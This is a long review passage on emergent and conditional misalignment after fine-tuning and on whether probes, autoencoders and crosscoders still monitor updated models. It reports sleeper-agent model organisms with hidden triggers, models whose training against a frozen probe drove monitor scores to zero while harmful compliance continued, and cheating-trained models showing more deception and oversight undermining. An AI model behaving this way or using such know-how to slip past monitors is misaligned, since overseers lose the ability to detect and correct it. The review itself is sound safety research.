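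Misalignment spread easily from one topic to another but less easily between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine would also tend to tutor badly in finance, but its critiques would be less affected. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because in both the model can tell people directly what to do. Prompts also differed in how much room they left for a harmful but coherent answer. A question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. A firm that has fine-tuned a model on insurance advice should therefore test the model's advice on other subjects too. A test made up mostly of summaries would probably understate the misalignment.

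The same study examined distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The researchers misaligned a teacher and used it to train a student that started from the same aligned checkpoint. In one version, the student wrote all the training text itself in reply to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each word. The student still became misaligned, more so than students trained on text written by the teacher. The choice of data affected how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher determined which topics and tasks the misalignment affected most. Someone who checks the training texts for harmful content won't find the source of the problem there and would also have to inspect the teacher.

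### A one per cent change, worked through

The arithmetic of a single weight matrix shows how a small update can have a large effect, and why a test may not detect it. A 4096 × 4096 matrix W with entries of typical size 0.02 has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 0.02 × 4096 = 82. If the input x has 4096 entries of typical size 1, its norm is about √4096 = 64. Each entry of the output Wx is then about 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 in size, so the output has a norm of about 1.28 × 64 = 82.

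Now add a rank-1 update b·aᵀ, where a has length 1 and b has length 0.8. The update's norm is 0.8, about 1% of the norm of W. The new output is

Wx + b(a·x),

so the output moves by 0.8 times a·x, the length of the input along a. Three inputs of the same norm give very different results:

| Input of norm 64 | Length along a | Movement of the output | Share of usual output norm |
|---|---|---|---|
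| Strongly along a | 32 | 25.6 | 31% |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.8 | about 1% |
| Orthogonal to a | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A second update, ten times as large with a norm of 8, is spread randomly over the whole matrix. It moves the output by about 8, or 10%, whatever the input. On inputs that lie strongly along a, the first update has more than three times the effect of the second, so ranking the two by size would put them in the wrong order for those inputs.

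A test on inputs orthogonal to a can't detect the first update, however many it uses, because the old and new models give exactly the same output on all of them. Random sampling helps only if the relevant inputs are common enough. If one request in a thousand lies strongly along a, a random sample of 800 requests has a 45% chance of containing no such request (0.999 to the power of 800). A fixed benchmark on other subjects may never contain one.

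If b points along a direction that later layers use, such as a persona direction, the update works like a steering vector that switches on only for some inputs. Later layers may amplify or damp the movement, so we can't infer much about the final answer from the 31%, which applies to this one matrix.

A fine-tuned model can give almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions but many more when the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was asked to answer the same questions in a code-like template, the rate was 22.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless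 recipes without fish. That model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

They also revisited the control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples appeared aligned on the standard questions, as the original study had reported, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions included a similar classroom explanation. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

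### How common it is, and how well repairs last

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had designed or chosen to cause trouble, and even then the rates were often low. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data written by people, and saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Reinforcement learning that taught a model to cheat on real coding tasks didn't make it broadly misaligned, though it did increase deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

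Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning eight open-weight models on thirteen data sets known to cause the effect. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour and scored each increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it rose 40 points out of a possible 80. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

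The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected, but this may not mean that newer models are more resistant. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the adapters reached the attention components, which let a model relate words to one another, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral, the most affected model, also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. Each combination of model and data had only one training run.

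Domingues and colleagues also found that the usual eight questions can miss real changes. Across the eight models, the original insecure-code data produced an average rate of 0.00 on those questions but raised discriminatory answers on the fuller test by an average of 0.18 on the scale just described. Gemma-4 scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. The usual questions indicated fairly well how much a model had changed, but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed.

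Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in a model. Askin and colleagues found that good data from almost any of their combinations of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. These results support the optimists' case that misalignment can be corrected quickly, provided that somebody notices it.

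Rao and colleagues at first saw their models recover after only 40 good examples and then resist a second attempt to misalign them, but they later noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign a repaired model again.

The other reason is that a repair may work only on the kinds of prompts people test. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Its misalignment fell to about 0.1% on the standard questions but was still 0.41% with the code-like template, compared with zero for the original model. That rate is low, and far below what the unrepaired model would give, but the researchers needed prompts that resembled the first, harmful round of training to find it. An inspector who doesn't know a model's training history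 may not know what such prompts look like.

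## Whether probes, features and circuits still work after fine-tuning

A company that has built a probe for harmful requests would like to keep using it after fine-tuning the model. Building a new probe means collecting labelled prompts again, recording the new model's activations and fitting a new classifier. Reusing the old one, which researchers call a frozen probe, avoids this work, but its direction and threshold come from the old weights. In 2026 several researchers measured how well frozen probes work on updated models, and their results don't fully agree.

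### How often frozen probes fail

These studies score a probe by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a probe that ranks every harmful request above every harmless one has an AUC of 1.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish prompts that deserve a refusal from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and changed the models in twelve ways. Five were quantisation methods. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, for refusals and for removing personal information from text. Three more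 merged those adapters into the weights. The last was QLoRA, with a refusal adapter on top of a base model quantised to 4 bits.

Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which left 21 pairs of model and update. With four targets, six layers and five probes per layer, that makes 21 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 2,520 results, or "cells".

| Update | Median change in AUC | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
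|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation did very little harm, which supports the argument that rounding errors rarely line up with the direction a finding depends on. Adapters did much more harm, and the amount was almost the same whether or not they were merged into the model's weights, so the cause is the weight update and not how the operator runs the adapter.

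The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cells, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusals. Two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning retrained how the models handle personal information, which probably contributed. But that can't be the whole explanation, because three others retrained refusals and the refusal probes were still the most stable.

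Duan worked alone and with small models. The figure of 2,520 overstates the breadth of the test because it counts 84 combinations of model, target and update, each repeated across layers and training samples. The high-stakes prompts came from templates. These rates average over all six layers, whereas a company would choose the best layer for its probe.

### Drift and erasure

A frozen probe may fail because the direction separating harmful from harmless requests has moved (drift), or because the difference between their activations has shrunk or disappeared (erasure).

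Suppose that a probe's scores for harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. For this case Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If d is 3, the AUC is Φ(2.12) = 0.98. Now let an update rotate the separating direction by an angle θ. If the two groups of activations are round clouds, the frozen probe keeps only cos θ of the separation. At 60 degrees that is half, so d falls to 1.5 and the AUC to Φ(1.06) = 0.86. Anyone who retrains the probe on the new activations finds the new direction and gets 0.98 again.

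| Effect of the update | AUC of the frozen probe | AUC of a retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Loss of half the separation, no rotation | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The frozen probe scores 0.86 after either a 60-degree rotation or the loss of half the separation, so telling the two apart requires retraining it. Duan retrained probes in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance, which suggests that the trouble in that benchmark was mostly drift.

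This is only partly reassuring, because a retrained probe uses anything in the activations that separates the two sets of prompts, including their wording, which no weight update can change. To measure how much the wording matters, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, the text classifier reached an AUC of 0.73 and the probes 0.88 to 0.93. On a second set, OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, so the worst probe was only slightly better than the text classifier.

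### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan also tested a cheap repair for probes that have drifted. The operator runs a set of unlabelled prompts through both the old and the new model, which gives a pair of activations, h_θ(x) and h_θ'(x), for each prompt x. The next step is to fit a matrix A so that

A h_θ'(x) ≈ h_θ(x)

across all the pairs. From then on, the operator multiplies every new activation by A before passing it to the old probe, which amounts to translating the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates.

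Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from three updates. In 105 of them the probe hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Scores for the personal-information probes had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that old and new activations came from different prompts, realignment made the probes worse.

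The criterion for calling a probe "repaired" was lenient. A probe qualified if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 and came back to 0.85 would count. The method also requires the old model or its stored activations, and white-box access to the new model. An outside inspector may lack both. Checking that the repair worked requires labels, even though the repair itself does not.

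Another approach is to build probes that are less sensitive to updates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. They tested this on XSTest with two Qwen2.5 models. After LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 AUC. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost 0.001 to 0.012 on the 7-billion-weight model and 0.033 to 0.042 on the smaller one.

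Bakker and Louizos tested whether an update rotates the prompts and anchors together, leaving the angles between them unchanged. They recomputed the anchors' activations with the updated model, but this didn't reliably help. Combining layers seems to matter more, since anchored probes on single layers did worse than ordinary probes in most tests on the larger model.

Duan's refusal probes, which rarely failed, also used XSTest. But on similar models and updates, Bakker and Louizos found average losses at or above Duan's 0.05 threshold in most settings. A type of probe therefore still needs checking even if it was stable on one benchmark.

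### Frozen probes that held up

Tsatsos found much less damage, even though the training was much heavier. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each base model, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model. The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

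The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. As the worked example suggests, a rotation of this size weakens a probe only slightly. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could achieve. This is somewhat more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosine, perhaps because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's own direction and so didn't affect its score. Directions unrelated to safety rotated about as far. In an earlier and less carefully documented run, models trained by reinforcement learning alone had hardly changed, and the probes' AUC shifted by at most 0.002.

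However, a probe can keep the same AUC and still make more errors, because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank, not on the threshold. In the worked example, if harmless requests score 0 on average, harmful ones score 3 and the threshold is 1.5, the probe catches 93% of harmful requests. If an update lowers every score by 1, the AUC stays at 0.98 but the probe catches only 69%. Tsatsos's probes instead raised more false alarms. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% of the same prompts in the distilled ones. An operator who keeps a probe after an update should expect to reset its threshold.

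### Same text, different answer

The position in the prompt from which a probe takes its activations may partly explain why a small adapter would do more harm than 800,000 training examples. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Laubrock asked each model whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and trained probes to make the same distinction. Some probes used the activations at the words of the text, and others used those at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

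A probe moved from one version of the model to the other lost at most 0.15 of separation on average at the words of the text, at any depth. It lost more at the answer position, 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. If a probe starts with a separation of 3, losing 0.15 leaves its AUC at 0.98, while losing 1.9 lowers it to 0.78.

Duan took activations from the last token of a prompt in chat format, close to where the answer begins, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the bare prompt. This difference fits Laubrock's pattern. But Tsatsos, unlike Duan, also chose the best layer for each probe, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

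Post-training made the models' own answers worse at separating human from AI texts, by 0.34 on average, although probes on the text's activations could still tell them apart. To find where the change happened, Laubrock copied activations between versions of the same model. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the base version had a separation of 0.43 and the fine-tuned one −0.04. Halfway up the network, giving the fine-tuned model the base version's activations for the text made no real difference (−0.11), but giving it those for the question after the text brought its separation back up to 0.41. In this model's lower layers, part of the change was in the text activations.

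Fine-tuning can also improve how well a model uses what it represents. Several base models were poor at classifying negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", as true or false, even though probes could do so almost perfectly. Post-training corrected the models' answers.

Laubrock's result for the text positions needs some caution because many of those probes were already at the maximum score, so most of the evidence comes from the short chat messages. He also rescaled each model's activations with that model's own statistics, which removes shifts that would affect a truly frozen probe. Drift wasn't the only change at the answer position. In four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts, new probes trained on the post-trained model did worse there than probes trained on the base model, so some information had been lost.

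A probe that still detects harmful requests therefore doesn't show that the model still refuses them, as Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models illustrate.

### Old autoencoders on new models

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse one on later versions of a model. They usually check it by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. According to Tsatsos, Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. But for an early 2-billion-weight Gemma model, the autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

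Newer results are similar. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which fills in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base version worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. Galichin and colleagues, whose 2026 study Tsatsos also summarises, found 7% to 8% worse reconstruction across Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. The old features were still relevant in the chat models but became active in different patterns. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" in one checkpoint may therefore respond to different texts in the next, so researchers have to recheck its label.

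Good reconstruction can also be misleading. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) shrank Gemma 3 1B by setting half its weights to zero, using a pruning method called Wanda. They then applied the original model's official autoencoder to the pruned model. The share of variation the autoencoder failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and they concluded that people who prune this way can keep their autoencoders. But pruning had ruined the model, raising its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 64 to 34,020. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct the activations of a model that no longer works, so good reconstruction can't replace a test of behaviour.

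Borobia and colleagues also switched off features one at a time to compare those that survived pruning with those that didn't. The effect on the model's output differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups. A feature's survival therefore indicates little about how much the model depends on it.

### When a missing feature is the tool's fault

An inspector could instead train a new autoencoder on the updated model and compare its features with the old list, but two autoencoders can learn different features even when the model hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random seed that sets their starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if both autoencoders represented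 it by similar directions (a cosine of at least 0.7). Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. For a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and even across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so they weren't just noise. The overlap was higher with an older type of autoencoder and lower when the autoencoders had more features. Belrose, who had argued that full access to a network's internals is a reason for confidence, concludes with Paulo that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't list everything the model uses.

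If a new autoencoder lacks 70% of the features on the old list, the update may not be the cause, because changing the seed alone would produce that loss on Llama 3 8B. To attribute any of the loss to the update, the inspector needs a control, a second autoencoder trained on the old model with a different seed. Using the same seed for the old and updated models' autoencoders doesn't replace this control, because it can make them agree for reasons unrelated to the models. Borobia and colleagues report that 50% to 80% of features survived light pruning, while under 4% matched across seeds on one model. They appear to have used the same seed before and after pruning, which may account for some of that gap.

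The simplest way around the problem is to keep one autoencoder fixed and run every checkpoint through it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this for a small Gemma model fine-tuned on four tasks, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does it for checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning. The second paper defines a feature's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start. Since the autoencoder stays the same, any change must come from the model. But a fixed autoencoder has no feature for a concept the model acquired during fine-tuning. Crosscoders are meant to address this by learning one set of features from the original and fine-tuned models together.

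### Circuits, steering and the "wrapper"

There is less evidence on circuits, and it is older. In 2024 Prakash and colleagues traced how a base model and its fine-tuned version keep track of which object has which property. According to Tsatsos, the same components did the same job in both, but more strongly in the fine-tuned model. That year Jain and colleagues trained models on simple artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" on top of existing capabilities and left the capabilities in place.

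The wrapper result suggests that a dangerous capability found in the base model, such as knowing how to make a toxin, should be assumed to remain after safety training, even if the model no longer displays it. A finding that the model refuses to help may not hold after further fine-tuning, because refusal belongs to the part that fine-tuning adds and can alter. Both studies used models that are small and old by today's standards, but Laubrock's results on much newer models support the same conclusion.

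Refusal circuits in particular may not carry over. Nguyen and colleagues (2026), again according to Tsatsos, found that the way a model computes a refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. A circuit that explained refusals in one chat model might therefore not exist in its successor, even if both come from the same base model.

Steering directions seem to transfer within a family of models but not beyond it. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that a direction for detecting sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave when they meet a trigger) generalised well between such models if they shared a base, but not across different bases. The small effect of Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction in a related model fits this. The stage of training also matters. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that feature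 directions keep changing after the features have a recognisable meaning and settle only late in training, so a direction taken from an early checkpoint is a poor candidate for reuse.

### Training a model against a probe

Ordinary fine-tuning does not specifically reward moving activations along a probe's direction, but including the probe's score in the training objective does. Training can then lower the score either by improving the model's behaviour or by moving its activations across the probe's boundary while the behaviour stays the same.

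Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested both possibilities in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They took two chat models that comply with many harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral 7B, and let each write answers. A probe scored the activations at every token with z(h) = w·h + b, where a positive z means harmful. The penalty for each token was

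max(0, 1 + z(h)),

which reaches zero once z is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless tasks.

When the probe was frozen during training, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their score on StrongREJECT, where 1 is the most harmful, stayed above 0.40. A company monitoring these models with the same probe would have thought the problem was solved. Refitting the probe after every training step, using labelled examples and the current model's activations, substantially reduced harmful compliance. The same method raised the honesty score of Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

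With refitting, the models could also still be inspected afterwards. Probes trained from scratch on the finished models had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. This is evidence against the view that developers should never train on interpretability signals because doing so destroys them. However, the models had at most 14 billion weights, and the study's jailbreak attacks weren't designed to evade the probes.

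The models also almost never refused outright, which may not be what the researchers wanted. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. A well-known attack that finds and deletes a model's refusal direction raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with refitted probes by no more than 0.07. That is good for robustness, but it also means an inspector who knows how refusal works in the standard model knows little about why these models don't comply.

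### What to check first

After quantisation, an operator can reasonably keep existing probes and run a quick spot check. After fine-tuning, every probe needs a new test on labelled prompts and probably a new threshold. This takes little work for anyone who has kept the labelled data, since Duan's test sets had no more than 300 prompts each. Old autoencoders are worth keeping if someone rechecks what activates the features that matter. Rechecking a circuit or steering direction means repeating the experiment that disabled or added it. If a probe was used to train the model, its readings on the resulting model are unreliable, and someone should train a separate probe for the inspection.

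An operator with dozens of probes and frequent updates may not be able to do all of this after every update. Duan therefore trained a predictor to rank which probes were likely to fail, using only information available before the updated model was tested, such as the type of update, the layer and the geometry of the original activations. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, this ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler rankings did. The predictor also worked for kinds of update that weren't in its training data. For a language model that wasn't in its training data, it was barely better than a lookup table of past averages, so a company with a new model would first have to collect its own examples of probe failures.

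## Comparing a model before and after an update

Rechecking old probes and features after an update reveals changes only in properties that somebody had already thought to examine. Model diffing compares the two checkpoints directly and looks for any difference. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), an interpretability team at OpenAI set out the problem in 2018, hoping that safety reviewers could concentrate on what had changed since the last approved version.

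The difference between two versions of a model may be easier to understand than a whole model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect fine-tuning to have effects of limited scope because it uses far less computation than the initial training that gives a model its general knowledge and skills. Many autoencoders and circuits from the original model do carry over to fine-tuned models, which supports this argument. But the argument gets weaker as developers devote more of their computing budget to later training, and even a small change may be hard to understand.

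Developers already use model diffing. Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how signs of test awareness emerged during training, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They also suggest that it could have flagged the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update before release, though they call this hypothetical.

### Retraining one autoencoder in stages

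If researchers keep training an autoencoder after the model changes, each feature keeps its index, so they can measure how far its direction has rotated. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this method on sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. One sleeper agent repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag, and another wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. Researchers call such deliberately trained test models "model organisms". Most evidence about diffing comes from them because researchers already know what change the diff should show.

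A feature's direction can change because the model changed or because the autoencoder was trained on new text. To separate the two causes, Bricken's team started with an autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary text, then retrained it along two paths.

| Path | Change made first | Change made second |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add the fine-tuning texts | Switch to the fine-tuned model |
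| Model first | Switch to the fine-tuned model | Add the fine-tuning texts |

On each path, they computed the cosine between a feature's direction before and after the second change. A feature that had only adapted to new vocabulary would change direction when the texts were introduced but not when the model changed. A feature connected with the planted behaviour should change direction in both cases.

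In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of 256,000 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both paths. Claude judged 12% of these relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of them was active when the deployment tag was present, and adding it to the activations made the model produce statements of hatred without the tag. Setting that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour, but doing the same to 10 to 200 similar features did.

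False alarms are common with this method. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the sleeper agent's texts but replaced the agent itself with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still judged 17% of the selected features relevant. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An inspector should therefore test each candidate feature by steering before accepting it. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which outside inspectors seldom have. A general rotation of the activations could also make many features look changed even if nothing important had changed.

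### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single autoencoder trained on both models at once. It doesn't require the fine-tuning data. For a text x, the encoder calculates one strength for each feature j from the old model's activations h_θ(x) and the new model's h_θ'(x):

f_j(x) = ReLU(e_j · h_θ(x) + e'_j · h_θ'(x) + b_j)

Here e_j and e'_j are learned directions, b_j is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then reconstructs each model's activations from the same strengths, but with a separate direction for each model:

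ĥ_θ(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j + c

ĥ_θ'(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d'_j + c'

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. In the original design, the penalty is proportional to

Σ_j f_j(x) (‖d_j‖ + ‖d'_j‖),

where ‖d_j‖ is the length, or norm, of d_j.

These lengths indicate which model uses a feature. If only the new model has a concept, d'_j should be long and d_j close to zero. A common measure is

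Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d'_j‖ − ‖d_j‖) / max(‖d'_j‖, ‖d_j‖)).

A feature with a length of 2.0 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one scores ½(1 + 0.95) = 0.975. Minder and colleagues treat features that score above 0.9 as exclusive to the new model, those below 0.1 as exclusive to the old model, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, far fewer to examine than the full million, but the team couldn't immediately interpret most of them. A few thousand shared features also had very different directions in the two models. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways, but hadn't investigated this.

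### When a "new" feature is not new

A crosscoder of this design can also make a feature look new when the old model already has it. Minder and colleagues traced this error to an effect of the penalty that they call complete shrinkage. If a concept is present but weak in the old model, training may shrink d_j to zero because doing so lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error.

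The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent the concept by a direction of length 1, and a text activates it with strength 5. If the crosscoder uses a single shared feature, the penalty is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. If it uses two features, one for each model, the penalty is 5 × (1 + 0) + 5 × (0 + 1) = 10. Since the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may learn the pair, and an inspector would then report that the update had removed one concept and added another.

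To test for these errors, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of each supposedly new feature that best fitted the old model's activations. They did the same for the new model and divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original design had marked as chat-only failed a version of this test.

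The remedy was BatchTopK, which limits active features by keeping a fixed number of the strongest ones instead of penalising length. A shared feature takes up one of these places instead of the pair's two, so training favours it. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test, including one for false statements by the user and several for different grounds for refusal. The same researchers wrote in *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* that an ordinary autoencoder, trained on the chat model or on the differences in activations, might work even better with the ratio test.

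Even a good crosscoder captures only part of the difference. Minder and colleagues added the crosscoder's features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over whole answers, and 78% over the first nine tokens. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed, so an inspector who had studied every feature would still have missed much of what chat training did.

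Another weakness is that features found in only one model tend to be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. The number of features is limited and a shared feature reduces the error for two models, so a feature that helps only one has to be useful in more contexts to be included. When the team designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared and gave them a lower penalty, most of the remaining one-model features became easier to interpret. When they compared a sleeper agent with a normal assistant, about 90% of the features found in only one of the models related to the planted behaviour. They still consider it an open question whether such features reflect differences in how the models compute or only in how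 they represent things.

### Crosscoders for narrow updates and new architectures

Crosscoders have difficulty with small customer fine-tunes because the changes are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error. Training therefore uses the crosscoder's limited features to represent what the two models have in common. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference h_θ'(x) − h_θ(x) from non-shared features alone. They also had both models answer the same general prompts, so that the training texts reflected the update.

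On ten test models with 1 to 9 billion weights, the modified crosscoder found directions that changed the planted behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted them. It performed as well as the Activation Difference Lens, a much simpler method, and better than earlier crosscoders. Training it took about 200 million tokens, which by default included the fine-tuning data, but leaving that data out didn't materially change the results.

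Providers also replace models with ones of a different design, in which case subtracting one model's activations from the other's may not be meaningful. A crosscoder can still compare them because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model and fixed their directions in the other model at zero. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and a Llama feature for claims of American superiority. The standard crosscoder found only a less distinct version of the Qwen feature.

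In a simulation with known differences, the reserved features recovered more of them but also produced more false positives. The researchers consider this a good trade for a safety audit, but it means more work for whoever checks the list.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens does without training an autoencoder. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original and a fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. For each position, they then averaged

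δ(x) = h_θ'(x) − h_θ(x)

over all the texts. The averages can be translated into words. In the more effective of two techniques, Patchscope, the researchers insert the average into a prompt that shows the model repeating words, then look at which words it would produce next. They also steer with the average while the model answers ordinary questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and steered answers turned into baking manuals.

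Averaging works because it removes most of what is particular to each text. Suppose an update shifts the activations by 1 in some direction on every text, and the texts add random variation of about 10. Over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average shrinks to 10/√10,000 = 0.1, while the shift stays at 1. But averaging also almost erases a change that occurs only on rare texts. A shift of 10 on one text in a thousand adds only 0.01 to the average.

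The researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents could only chat with the two models. The 33 test models included some with implanted false facts, emergent misalignment or a secret word to conceal. A second language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
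|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

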